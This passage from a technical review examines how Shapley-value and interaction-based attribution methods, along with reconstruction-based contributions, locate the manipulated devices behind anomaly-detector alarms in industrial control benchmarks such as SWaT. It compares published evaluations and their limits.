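When a detector reads a window of past readings, each signal adds one input per time step. With 50 time steps, as in the detectors of Fung and colleagues, 51 signals become 2,550 inputs, which form more than three million pairs. In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) group the inputs before computing Shapley values, so a coalition keeps or replaces a whole group at once. Their SWaT detector reads ten seconds at a time. They dropped seven signals that never vary and gave each actuator state its own yes/no input, which left 44 devices and 690 inputs per window. They grouped these inputs by second, by device or by process stage.

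| Units to score | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 process stages | 15 | 20 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 seconds | 45 | 120 | 210 | 1,024 |
| 44 devices | 946 | 13,244 | 135,751 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| 690 inputs | 237,705 | 54.5 million | 9.4 billion | 5 × 10^207 |

For each group, ShaTS sets a quota of coalitions to draw at each size from those that exclude the group. It measures how much the detector's output changes when the group joins each coalition, averages the changes within each size, and then averages across sizes. The quotas total about 20 times the number of groups, or 880 coalitions for each device's score. For a process stage, they total about 120, but only 32 coalitions exclude a given stage. ShaTS uses all 32, so the stage scores are exact for the chosen reference windows.

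The detector caught 21 of the 28 SWaT attacks in the test data. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that ShaTS ranked an attacked device first in 14 of the 21 and an attacked stage first in 19. They report 6 and 8 for KernelSHAP, whose scores they added up by device or stage afterwards. Their attack-by-attack results support device counts of only 13 for ShaTS and 5 for KernelSHAP. In these results, ShaTS did worse on attacks that targeted several devices, which matters for joint causes. It ranked the right device first in 10 of the 13 attacks on a single device, but ranked an attacked device first in only 3 of the 8 attacks on several. In 7 of those 8, its top three contained at most one of the attacked devices.

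Some of the gap between the method and KernelSHAP may come from sampling error, because KernelSHAP drew 3,428 coalitions to estimate 690 scores, about five per score. The detector learned from labelled attacks, and because the researchers split each stretch of 1,000 time steps into training and test parts, it had often trained on other moments of the attack it was explaining. Its explanations of a new attack could be worse.

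Grouping signals by device before computing Shapley values gives the same device scores as adding up the signals' separate values if the detector has no interactions. Otherwise the scores can differ. Suppose two readings from a pump and one from a valve have a three-way interaction. Adding up the separate values gives the pump two thirds of it, while grouping gives each device half.

Grouping hides every interaction inside a group. Grouping by device hides interactions between one device's readings at different times, such as a valve opening and closing within ten seconds. The loss is more serious when the groups are process stages. In the study by Fung and colleagues, the top three devices on the operator's screen all belong to the filtration stage, so an interaction among them would be hidden in that stage's score. Grouping by second hides all interactions between devices at the same moment.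 ShaTS also doesn't report interactions between groups, because Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the groups involved. However, the 64 stage coalitions would be enough to calculate every interaction among the six stages exactly.

### Regression, stratified sampling and exact tree algorithms

KernelSHAP-IQ estimates the Shapley interaction index by kernel regression, a weighted fit of the kind KernelSHAP and Faith-Shap also use. It works well if groups larger than the chosen order contribute little. Without further assumptions, a regression needs at least as many coalitions as there are scores to estimate. For SWaT, that means at least 1,326 coalitions for an explanation of order 2 and 22,151 for one of order 3.

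Stratified sampling, which ShaTS uses for its scores, can also estimate interactions. SVARM-IQ groups coalitions by size and averages within each group. This saves the most work when coalitions of the same size have similar values.

Muschalik and colleagues compared such estimators on 100 benchmark games, each a value function from one application of machine learning. For games with up to 16 players, they computed the exact interactions by evaluating every coalition. For larger games, they used trees or synthetic functions with known interactions. They measured each estimator's squared error and how many of the five strongest interactions it found. The best estimator depended on the application. Kernel regression worked best for explaining individual predictions and a model's uncertainty, while stratified sampling worked best for valuing training data and choosing models for an ensemble.

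Their plausible explanation is that when the players are batches of training data, a larger coalition usually produces a better model, so the coalition's size predicts much of its value. By contrast, an individual prediction can jump when a single feature joins. The data-valuation games also contained more high-order interactions, which a low-order regression cannot fit. An alarm is an individual prediction, so regression is the natural first choice for explaining it, unless triggering it requires many devices at once.

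For decision trees, TreeSHAP-IQ calculates interactions exactly from the tree's structure, without sampling coalitions. In Oh's tests with eight features, it took 0.01 seconds per case for boosted trees, compared with 0.20 seconds for a general method that runs the model on every coalition. For a random forest, it took 0.26 seconds, compared with 1.8. The forecasting networks that monitor SWaT are not trees, but trees can be trained to approximate them.

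### Letting trees imitate the detector

The next assumption is sparsity: only a few of the possible interactions are large. *SPEX* looks for these few in the Fourier transform of the value function,

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^d} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

which compares coalitions that contain an even number of $T$'s members with those that contain an odd number. Fixed formulas turn these coefficients into Shapley values and interaction indices. *SPEX* (2025) prefers them to Möbius values because small errors in $v$ stay small in the Fourier coefficients, whereas the Möbius transform can amplify them.

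SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) get equally faithful explanations from about a tenth as many runs by also assuming hierarchy, meaning that when a group of features has a large coefficient, its subgroups do too. They checked this on 20 examples from each of two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and matching captions to images. For the groups with the strongest coefficients, on average more than 80 per cent of the subgroups with one fewer feature were also among the strongest. Boosted trees suit this pattern because they add one feature at a time.

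A plant can satisfy or violate the hierarchy assumption. The assumption holds for the alarm that needs four devices, because all 16 Fourier coefficients have the same size, 1/16. It can fail for the two flow meters on one pipe. If both deviate by 3, the anomaly score is 9 with either meter's deviation alone and 0 with neither or both. The pair's coefficient is then −4.5, while each meter's own coefficient is 0. A tree may miss the pair because neither meter looks useful for its first split. If the deviations are 3 and −3, which is when the detector would raise an alarm, each meter's own coefficient is −9 and the assumption holds again.

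Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, improve on this with a method called ProxySHAP. For SWaT, its steps would be:

1. Draw $m$ coalitions and run the detector to get $v$ for each.
2. Train boosted trees to predict $v$ from 51 yes/no inputs, which state whether each signal keeps its observed value.
3. Calculate the interactions of these trees exactly.
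4. Where it helps, estimate the interactions in the trees' errors from the same $m$ coalitions, and add them to the result.

Step 3 is fast because a tree is a sum over its leaves. A coalition reaches a leaf if it contains certain signals and leaves out certain others, and each leaf adds its value, multiplied by a known weight, to an interaction. A tree that had learned the invented level-and-pump detector would have four leaves, whose weighted values add up to the interaction of 4 calculated earlier. Two signals have a nonzero interaction only if they are on the same path from root to leaf. Training takes time roughly proportional to $m \log m$, and extracting all the nonzero interactions takes time proportional to the number of leaves times $2^{\text{depth}}$. Extraction in ProxySPEX can grow as $4^{\text{depth}}$, so it has to truncate the result.

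Without step 4, the result describes the trees instead of the detector. The correction removes this bias but adds random error. For interactions of order $k \ge 2$, the variance is at most proportional to $d^{\,k-1}/m$, so for SWaT the bound for triples is 51 times the bound for pairs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $d^{\,k-1}$, which meant more than 10,000 coalitions in their medium-sized examples. On an image-text matching model with 60 to 72 features, the corrected version took about ten times as long and was no more accurate. SWaT's 44 active devices also exceed 30, so an operator in a hurry should leave the correction out.

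Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, with both small and large numbers of model runs. Many of the models in the tabular tests were boosted trees, which favours a tree-based substitute, but the advantage also held for neural networks. The tests used tables, text, images and graphs, so they don't show whether the advantage holds for windows of sensor readings.

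Methods that speed up the estimation of Shapley values do not necessarily speed up the estimation of interactions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses ProxySPEX to select a few important higher-order terms. It discards the Fourier terms for groups with an even number of members, including every pair, which do not affect Shapley values. The additive, AND and OR alarms with identical scores differ only in the pair's coefficient and the constant term, so this method discards the information needed to tell them apart.

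### Tensor networks

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a tensor network instead of trees to approximate $v$. The values of $v$ fill a table with 51 yes/no dimensions, which the network stores as many small linked tables. This works if $v$ has low rank, meaning that a few numbers per link are enough to describe how the two sides of the link depend on each other.

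Once the network matches $v$, it gives a pair's Shapley interaction index without sampling:

1. Let every signal outside the pair keep its observed value with probability $t$, independently of the others. The pair's average interaction is then a polynomial in $t$, of degree at most 49 for SWaT.
2. Evaluate the network at 50 values of $t$, with both members of the pair observed, with each one alone and with neither. This takes 4 × 50 = 200 evaluations.
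3. Solve for the polynomial and average it over $t$ from 0 to 1.

In the four-device alarm, the other two devices are both abnormal with probability $t^2$. The average of $t^2$ is 1/3, which is the index calculated earlier. Estimating the interactions for all 1,275 pairs would take 255,000 evaluations of the network but no further runs of the detector.

If the network is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ for every coalition, the estimated interaction is off by at most $4\varepsilon$ for a pair and $2^k\varepsilon$ for a group of size $k$. On standard datasets, Heidari and colleagues matched the accuracy of KernelSHAP-IQ and ran 25 to 1,000 times faster. But they shared one trained network among similar cases, so explaining the first alarm of its kind would also include the whole training time.

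Heidari and Rabusseau arrange the small tables in the shape of the input graph. For molecules, as few as 50 model runs gave Shapley values almost proportional to the exact ones, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. A plant's piping and control diagram could serve as such a graph. However, the reduction in model runs depends on distant devices influencing the output mostly through the devices between them, which may not hold for a detector that reads all signals at once.

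### Screening signals before testing pairs

Oh first looks for signals that interact with any other signal. As in the earlier check, he compares the effect of inserting each signal alone with the effect of removing it, but he repeats this for many reference states. He averages the absolute difference over these states, keeps the 12 signals with the highest averages, and tests only their 66 pairs.

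With 100 reference states, ranking 51 signals takes about 15,400 model runs. Estimating interactions for the 66 pairs among the top 12 signals takes at least 6,600 more, compared with 127,500 for all 1,275 pairs. Oh tested the procedure on data with up to 200 features, including five interacting pairs. The ten interacting features always ranked in the top 12.

| Method, 50 features | Share of true pairs found | Seconds per case |
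|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.71 | 41.0 |
| Screening, then pairs | 0.71 | 4.0 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | 0.81 | 3.7 |
| k-SII | 0.79 | 2.4 |

Screening did no worse than Oh's full test, but the established indices found more pairs. With 200 features, screening found 61% of the pairs in 15 seconds, while TreeSHAP-IQ found 74% in 17 seconds.

The cutoff assumes that few signals interact. If more than 12 do, as they might in a plant with many control loops, it discards some of them. Oh tests each pair with all other signals at their observed values, which can also miss a redundant cause. Suppose any one of three devices is enough to raise an alarm, and all three are abnormal. Each passes the screening step, but every pair scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 because the third device keeps the alarm on in all four cases.

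### The checkerboard experiment

An interaction can be hard to measure even when every coalition is available, because each value of $v$ is estimated from a limited number of reference states. Bordt and von Luxburg isolated this problem with a checkerboard function, which outputs 0 or 1 depending on the colour of the square that contains the input. On a board with $k$ dimensions, the function consists of a single interaction among $k$ features. They evaluated all coalitions, estimated $v$ with between 100 and 1,000,000 samples, and computed explanations up to order 10.

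With enough samples, a three-way interaction could be estimated precisely. A seven-way interaction could be detected reliably, but estimating it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples. When there were too few samples for the size of the interaction, the explanations showed lower-order effects that the function does not have.

Part of the reason is that a three-way Möbius value adds and subtracts 8 values of $v$, and a seven-way one 128. If the errors in $v$ are independent and of similar size, the typical error is 2.8 times that of a single value for the three-way interaction and 11.3 times for the seven-way one. An explanation up to order 10 also includes many groups whose true effect is zero, where these errors can look like small interactions. An engineer who sees several weak pairs in an alarm should therefore repeat the calculation with other reference states before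 looking for a cause.

The estimators from 2025 and 2026 reduce the number of coalitions but do not remove this error, because they compute $v$ from the same kind of average. Using one fixed set of reference states for all coalitions makes the calculation repeatable, but the result still depends on that set.

### Explaining an alarm within seconds

Franco de la Peña and colleagues set a limit of one second per window because SWaT records its signals once a second. That limit makes sense for a continuously updated display, but an operator starting a manual investigation after a single alarm could probably wait ten seconds.

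On a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, ShaTS stayed within the one-second limit with 2,000 coalitions and 40 reference windows, even when each window covered 60 time steps. That is at least 80,000 detector inputs a second, although the detector tested was small and a larger one would be slower. At that speed, evaluating all 64 coalitions of SWaT's six stages with 500 reference windows would take less than half a second and give the exact interactions among the stages for that reference set.

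Estimating interactions between pairs of devices is also feasible. Butler and colleagues used between $2d\log_2 d$ and $8d\log_2 d$ coalitions, which for 51 signals means about 580 to 2,300. Evaluating these would take the detector 0.3 to 1.2 seconds with 40 reference windows and 4 to 15 seconds with 500, plus the time to train the trees. Estimating triples is much less certain to work with this many coalitions, because there are 20,825 triples to distinguish with at most about 2,300 coalitions, and the correction for the trees' errors is too noisy to help.

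The operator's software can check the estimate before showing it. It can hold back a few hundred coalitions from training and compare the trees' predictions for them with the detector's output, much as Butler and colleagues do with 1,000 test inputs per case. Accurate predictions are evidence that the estimates of the large interactions are right, though not every small one. If the predictions are poor, the software should show only the interactions among stages, which do not depend on the trees.

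## How well do per-feature scores locate an attacked device?

Per-feature scores narrow the search for an attacked device but usually don't identify it. When Fung and colleagues tested five detectors on recorded attacks and simulated manipulations, the manipulated device had the largest error in at most 39 per cent of detected cases. It ranked in the top ten in up to 72 per cent. One reason is that devices are coupled, so a fault in one can also raise the errors of healthy ones.

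### How blame spreads to healthy devices

An attack on one device can raise the scores of healthy ones by changing how the plant runs, as when the false level reading in SWaT's third stage made a healthy pump depart from its usual pattern. The calculation can also raise their scores, because a monitor that rebuilds each reading from all the others carries a faulty reading's error into its estimates of the rest. Process engineers call this smearing and know it from contribution plots, which are bar charts of how much each device adds to an alarm.

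The classic monitor of this kind is the detector based on principal component analysis, which rebuilds readings from a few normal patterns. Let $x$ hold the readings, each in standard deviations from its normal average, and let the columns of $P$ hold the patterns, so that the rebuilt readings are $PP^{\mathsf T}x$. The residual $\tilde{x} = \tilde{C}x$, with $\tilde{C} = I - PP^{\mathsf T}$, is the part that these patterns cannot reproduce. The monitor raises an alarm if the sum of the squared residuals, called the SPE, exceeds a limit. A contribution plot shows each device's own term in that sum, which Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, write as

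$$c_i = \tilde{x}_i^2 = \Bigl(\sum_j \tilde{c}_{ij}\, x_j\Bigr)^2$$

where $\tilde{c}_{ij}$ is an entry of $\tilde{C}$. The inner sum runs over all devices, so a wrong reading from device $j$ changes the contribution of every device $i$ for which $\tilde{c}_{ij}$ is not zero. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, show that smearing tends to be stronger between devices that are correlated in normal data. It also depends on how many patterns the monitor keeps.

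An invented example is a tank with three signals: inflow $x_1$, outflow $x_2$ and the rate $x_3$ at which the level changes. This rate is proportional to inflow minus outflow. If the two flows have a correlation of 7/8 and each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average, then $x_3 = 2(x_1 - x_2)$, and a monitor that keeps two patterns has an SPE of $(2x_1 - 2x_2 - x_3)^2/9$. Suppose the rate signal reads 9 standard deviations too high while both flows are at their averages.

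| | Inflow | Outflow | Level change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Residual | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Reconstruction-based contribution | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Each healthy flow meter gets a contribution four times as large as the faulty level signal's. The bars would have the same 4:4:1 ratio whichever signal failed, because the monitor checks only one relation and the bars reflect each signal's weight in it.

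### Correcting one reading at a time

Alcala and Qin propose a different score, shown in the fourth row of the table. For each device, they find the value that makes the SPE as small as possible while the other readings stay as they are. The resulting fall in the SPE is the device's reconstruction-based contribution:

$$\text{RBC}_i = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^2}{\tilde{c}_{ii}}$$

They prove that if only one sensor deviates from its average, no other sensor can have a larger RBC. This holds because $\tilde{C}$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $\tilde{c}_{ii}\tilde{c}_{jj} \ge \tilde{c}_{ij}^2$ for every pair of sensors. Ordinary contributions don't guarantee this, however large the fault.

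The guarantee allows ties, and all three readings tie in the tank example. Raising the inflow by 4.5, lowering the outflow by 4.5 or lowering the level signal by 9 would each restore the balance, so the balance alone is not enough to tell which reading is wrong. A second level sensor would break the tie, with an RBC of 42.9 for the faulty level sensor, 33.9 for the healthy one and 2.4 for each flow meter.

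With the averages as reference, the Shapley values pick out the level signal because they also depend on both flows being at their averages. As with the two meters on one pipe, they would miss a flow meter stuck at its average.

Alcala and Qin also simulated 2,000 faults of random size in a process with six sensors. Among the faults the SPE detected, ordinary contributions to the SPE ranked the faulty sensor first in 78.3 per cent of cases and RBC did so in 90.9 per cent. With an index that combines the SPE with a second alarm statistic, the rates were 95.3 and 97.9 per cent. Even when RBC finds the right sensor, its other scores can be misleading. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) describes a test in which RBC identified a biased sensor but also gave high scores to four healthy variables.

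### Faults in several sensors at once

Suppose the tank's inflow meter and level signal both read 9 too high. The contributions are again 4, 4 and 1, and each RBC is again 9. The Shapley values are 18 for the inflow, 0 for the healthy outflow and −9 for the faulty level signal. The inflow error alone would give an SPE of 36 and the level error alone 9, but together they partly cancel and give 9. The interaction is therefore 9 − 36 − 9 = −36. Shapley values split this equally between the two faulty signals, so the level signal scores 9 − 18 = −9, which is lower than the healthy outflow meter's score.

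Alcala and Qin extend their method to several sensors by correcting a whole group $G$ together. With $\tilde{x}_G$ for the group's residuals and $\tilde{C}_{GG}$ for its block of the matrix, the group's score is

$$\text{RBC}_G = \tilde{x}_G^{\mathsf T}\, \tilde{C}_{GG}^{-1}\, \tilde{x}_G$$

This is a joint score, but someone has to choose which sensors to group. A larger group also makes it easier to cancel an error, because more readings can be adjusted. With two level sensors on the tank, the monitor checks two relations, and for five of the six sensor pairs, adjusting both readings can bring the SPE to zero whatever the fault. The score alone therefore cannot show how many sensors are faulty.

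Later researchers tried to avoid this choice. In the thesis *Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring*, Alcala-Perez corrects suspect sensors one after another. In *Reconstruction-based contribution approaches for improved fault diagnosis using principal component analysis*, Mnassri, El Adel and Ouladsine (2015) offer two methods for faults that involve several directions, but one of the methods requires knowing those directions beforehand. According to *Multivariate/minor fault diagnosis with severity level based on Bayesian decision theory*, Mnassri and colleagues also proved that when several faults occur together, a healthy variable can have a larger single RBC than a faulty one.

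Van den Kerkhof and colleagues tested a much simpler alternative, sorting the sensors by how far each reading is from its average. When two of six simulated sensors were off by the same amount, sorting identified the pair more often overall than any of the contribution formulas. Ordinary contributions to the SPE never identified it in more than 7 per cent of cases. The researchers therefore advise using all the signals together to detect a fault but examining each one separately to locate it, unless the patterns have a clear physical meaning.

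That advice removes the smearing caused by the calculation, but not the smearing that occurs when other devices in the plant react to a false reading. Their simulation had no such reactions, whereas SWaT's controllers respond to false readings within seconds.

### 156 manipulations and five detectors

The evaluation by Fung and colleagues includes those reactions and covers all 156 manipulations they counted in SWaT, WADI and the simulated Tennessee Eastman process. Earlier tests were far smaller. Kravchik and Shabtai reported that a few of the largest errors pointed to the right place in eight out of ten SWaT attacks, and another team tested only two attacks on a different system.

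Two of the five detectors treat each signal separately. The autoregressive model (AR) forecasts a signal from its last ten values, and PASAD compares a signal's recent behavior with its normal behavior. The other three are neural networks that forecast all signals together. One is convolutional (CNN) and two are recurrent (GRU and LSTM).

Fung and colleagues first ran a controlled benchmark to choose attribution methods. They changed one signal in a normal window by two standard deviations and treated the detector's original forecast as the truth, so that this signal was the only source of error. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA did best. For the CNN on SWaT, sorting by raw error gave the changed signal an average rank (lower is better) more than four times as large as any of these three methods did.

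The order was reversed on the attacks. The next table shows the results at the moment of the alarm. AvgRank is the manipulated device's rank divided by the number of signals, averaged over all detected manipulations, so lower is better.

| Detector | Detected | Largest error is the right device | Right device in top ten errors | AvgRank, raw error | AvgRank, saliency | AvgRank, SHAP | AvgRank, LEMNA |
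|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 | – | – | – |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 | – | – | – |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.242 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 | 0.248 | 0.214 | 0.236 |

A random order of 51 signals would have an AvgRank of about 0.51, so all of these lists do better than chance. But an AvgRank of 0.141 corresponds to seventh place for the attacked device in SWaT and 17th in WADI. Sorting by raw error, which takes no extra computation, beat all three attribution methods with every neural network.

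AR and PASAD did worst, although they examine each signal separately, as Van den Kerkhof and colleagues recommend. Fung and colleagues say the likely reason is that these detectors cannot account for relations between signals. A network that has learned that a pump follows a level reading can predict the pump's reaction, while a detector that monitors only the pump flags that reaction as anomalous. Other factors probably contributed, since the detectors also differ in design, in alarm threshold and in which manipulations they caught.

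### What AvgRank leaves out

AvgRank is a poor measure of how often the attacked device appears at the top of the list. The CNN has the worst AvgRank of the three networks, but its largest error is on the attacked device most often. A few very poor rankings can outweigh many perfect ones in the average. AvgRank also depends on whether the attacked device is 20th or 50th, which makes no difference to an operator who inspects only five devices.

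The figures at the time of the alarm also exclude every manipulation the detector missed. The GRU has the best AvgRank but detected the fewest manipulations, only 20 of the 43 in SWaT. The LSTM's AvgRank covers 34, so the two scores describe different sets of cases.

An explanation can point to the right part of the plant and still do badly on AvgRank, which depends only on the rank of the attacked device. In an attack on the inlet valve MV101, the two highest scores that Franco de la Peña and colleagues obtained with ShaTS belonged to the level sensor and the flow sensor of the same stage. An operator who followed those scores would have gone to the right tank.

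AvgRank is least informative about joint causes. Suppose an attack on SWaT manipulates two devices. One method ranks them 1st and 27th, and another ranks both 14th. Both methods have an AvgRank of 14/51, or 0.27, but only the first has an attacked device in its top ten.

### The timing of the explanation

A late alarm can undermine an explanation, as happened in the SWaT attack on AIT504, a conductivity sensor. The attackers set its reading to 16, which made the reverse-osmosis stage shut down, but the sensor's own prediction error was too small to trigger the GRU detector. Errors from other devices triggered it more than 100 seconds late, and by then the 50 readings before the alarm were full of those devices' reactions.

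A window that ends when the attack begins contains only normal data, which is the opposite problem. *DARTs* (2025) describes a similar pattern with another detector. During an attack on AIT504, a group of affected signals scored high, although the anomaly was not immediately visible in AIT504 itself. *DARTs* then defines the root cause as the whole affected group, which makes the result look better but doesn't help an operator find the attacked sensor.

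Fung and colleagues divided the manipulations by how long the detector took to raise the alarm. These are the AvgRank values for the CNN:

| Time steps before the alarm | Manipulations | Raw error | Saliency | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50–99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

Fung and colleagues conclude that explanations are usually best when the alarm comes after 50 to 99 steps, but only 9 to 12 manipulations per network fall into that range. Their finding that early alarms have the worst explanations is clearer. If the alarm comes after five steps, only five of the 50 readings in the window were taken during the attack. Late alarms are less of a problem than the AIT504 case suggests, because raw error and LEMNA both did better on late alarms than on early ones with all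 three networks.

They then started the window exactly when the manipulation began. AvgRank improved in 10 of the 12 combinations of network and method, but not for raw errors with the GRU or the LSTM. LEMNA improved most, as its AvgRank fell from 0.246 to 0.112 with the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 with the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 with the LSTM. The GRU's 0.083 corresponds to about fourth place in SWaT.

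An operator cannot reproduce this result directly, because the start times came from the labels. However, the same test shows that an explanation does not require an alarm. For manipulations that the networks missed, LEMNA's AvgRank was still between 0.106 and 0.136, while raw error's AvgRank rose to between 0.334 and 0.379. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest applying attribution methods to the stored readings afterwards, so that an engineer who knows the plant can try several possible start times.

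The start of a fault is harder to find when the fault is gradual. Fung and colleagues compared readings that jump to a false value with readings that drift to it, using five simulated cases that all three networks detected. With the CNN, the average delay before the alarm was 200 seconds for jumps and 1,232 seconds for drifts. LEMNA's AvgRank rose from 0.117 for jumps to 0.551 for drifts, which is no better than chance, while the AvgRank of raw error rose only from 0.075 to 0.147.

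### Sensors, valves and pumps

Whether raw error or an attribution method works better also depends on the type of device. These are the ranges of AvgRank across the three networks, with the window starting at the manipulation:

| Manipulated device | Raw error | Saliency | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.152–0.162 | 0.160–0.197 | 0.149–0.181 | 0.084–0.085 |
| Actuator with a continuous range | 0.306–0.385 | 0.047–0.059 | 0.039–0.059 | 0.034 |
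| Actuator with fixed states, such as on and off | 0.330–0.361 | 0.281–0.330 | 0.275–0.333 | 0.248–0.291 |

Raw error is poor at finding actuators, whether they have a continuous range or fixed states. The attribution methods are excellent at finding the continuous ones but poor at finding those with fixed states. Fung and colleagues suspect that this is because the methods treat an on/off state as a continuous reading. The type of plant may also matter, because the continuous actuators come largely from the chemical simulation and the on/off devices from the two water plants. The bottom row is the relevant one for SWaT, because its actuators are pumps and valves with fixed states.

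Larger manipulations were easier to locate with every method. For the three attribution methods, the correlation between AvgRank and the logarithm of the manipulation's size was between −0.43 and −0.61.

Since the methods fail in different cases, Fung and colleagues combined them. They scaled the raw error, saliency and LEMNA scores to a common range and added them up. For actuators, they multiplied the saliency and LEMNA scores by a weight $\beta$ before adding:

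$$s = s_{\text{error}} + \beta\,(s_{\text{saliency}} + s_{\text{LEMNA}})$$

The best weight was between 1.5 and 3.25 on all three datasets, both at the alarm and with the labelled start time. The combination beat each of its parts at most time steps. Without the labelled start time, it worked best with $\beta = 2.5$ and a wait of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. These settings were chosen on the same manipulations used to measure the result, so accuracy on new attacks may be lower. Still, adding up three lists is an easy improvement, and waiting half a minute matters little in a manual investigation.

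### Two choices that limit the evidence on joint causes

Fung and colleagues scored each manipulation separately, even when one attack involved several. A method therefore gets full credit for ranking two attacked devices highly, even if it doesn't indicate that they are connected. The evaluation cannot show whether an operator would recognise a joint cause, or whether either device alone would have raised the alarm.

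Manipulations were harder to locate when they were part of an attack on several devices. With the window starting at the manipulation, LEMNA's AvgRank was about 0.07 for single-device attacks and 0.25 for the others. SHAP's rose from between 0.14 and 0.16 to between 0.23 and 0.24, while the differences for raw error were not statistically significant. LEMNA's decline is not clear evidence of an interaction effect, because all 89 simulated manipulations involve a single device. The comparison is therefore partly between a chemical simulation and two water plants with many on/off actuators, which LEMNA handles badly anyway.

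The other choice was to use SHAP, LIME and LEMNA to explain only the forecast with the largest error, not the total error that raised the alarm. Suppose an attack manipulates devices A and B. Manipulating A gives the forecast for device C a squared error of 9, and manipulating B gives the forecast for device D a squared error of 8. SHAP would explain C's forecast and give B a score of 0, although B caused nearly half of the total error. The scores also miss any interaction that arises from squaring the errors, because the forecast itself is not squared.

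The poor results of SHAP and LEMNA at the time of the alarm are therefore evidence against this way of applying them. They don't show how well Shapley values of the total error would locate an attacked device, or whether interactions in that error would help.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent comparison in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. To score a sensor, they replace its readings in the window being explained with those from each of the three normal windows in which the other sensors behave most similarly, then average the fall in the anomaly score. They judge similarity in two ways, with a variational autoencoder (VAE) and with a mapping method called UMAP. They measure top-three recall, which is the average share of attacked devices whose scores are among the three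 highest.

| Method on SWaT | Top-three recall | Top-five recall |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.513 |
| Similar windows, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.523 |
| Similar windows, VAE | 0.537 | 0.601 |

The VAE version also beat ShaTS with each of the four other detectors tested. KernelSHAP's result is suspiciously poor, since picking three of the 51 devices at random would give an expected recall of 0.059. SHAP did clearly better than chance in the evaluation by Fung and colleagues. A low score for one implementation of KernelSHAP is therefore weak evidence against Shapley values.

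Mishra and colleagues did not include sorting by raw error, which takes almost no extra computation and performed best at the time of the alarm in the earlier study. In that study, the five largest errors included the manipulated device in 55 to 63 per cent of the cases detected with neural networks. The best new method's score of 0.601 is close to that range, but the two studies used different attacks and detectors, so it is still unknown whether the new method is better than sorting by raw error.

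Their results for each attack are more useful for studying joint causes. They number the SWaT attacks up to 41 but skip five numbers, which leaves 36 attacks and probably explains why SUTD and the dataset paper give different totals. Judging from the recall values, at least 12 of the 36 attacks have more than one labelled device. The VAE version's average top-three recall is 0.28 on those 12 and 0.67 on the rest. The UMAP version's averages are much closer, at 0.44 and 0.50. Both versions put all the attacked devices in the top three in only one of the 12 attacks, which involved two chemical sensors.

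This may be partly because Mishra and colleagues score sensors by replacing one at a time. Both devices in an OR alarm then score zero, because either one alone keeps the alarm on. Replacing pairs would reveal such cases. Avdalović and colleagues report that pairwise terms help most when an attack involves several components.

*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) also suggests that a detector can perform well without locating the anomaly. It tested three detectors that had performed well on its benchmark and found that their own scores for each signal were almost indistinguishable from random scores at locating the anomaly. This is worse than what Fung and colleagues found for raw errors, so the usefulness of such scores seems to depend heavily on the data and the kind of anomaly.

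Several newer methods that model the links between devices have so far had only small tests on SWaT. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) works through a case with a false tank-level reading. *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) compares its rankings with experts' judgements on four anomalies. The experts could see the method's scores when they chose, but for one of the four anomalies they named a different variable from the one the method ranked first.

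## Do pairwise terms locate attacked devices better?

The main evidence that pairwise terms help comes from Avdalović and colleagues, whose explainer includes a term for every pair of devices. When a SWaT attack involved several devices, their explainer ranked the attacked devices higher than SHAP, LEMNA and LIME did. But this result is based on eight attacks, and the explainers also differ in ways other than the pairwise terms. Over all the detected SWaT attacks, SHAP did better than their explainer.

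### A factorization machine fitted to one alarm

Avdalović and colleagues approximate the detector with a factorization machine, a model originally developed for recommendation systems. Like LIME's linear model, it has one weight per device, but it adds a product term for each pair:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is a device's reading, $w_i$ its linear weight and $b$ a constant. Each device also has a vector $v_i$ of $k$ numbers, and the weight of a pair is the dot product of its two vectors. With $k = 10$, the model estimates 510 vector entries for SWaT's 51 devices instead of 1,275 separate pair weights. However, the pair weights are no longer independent, because changing one device's vector changes its weights with the other 50.

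The explanation of an alarm takes five steps:

1. Make copies of the detector's input and add random noise with a variance of 0.05.
2. Run the detector on the copies, and give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
3. Fit the linear weights and the vectors to the detector's outputs.
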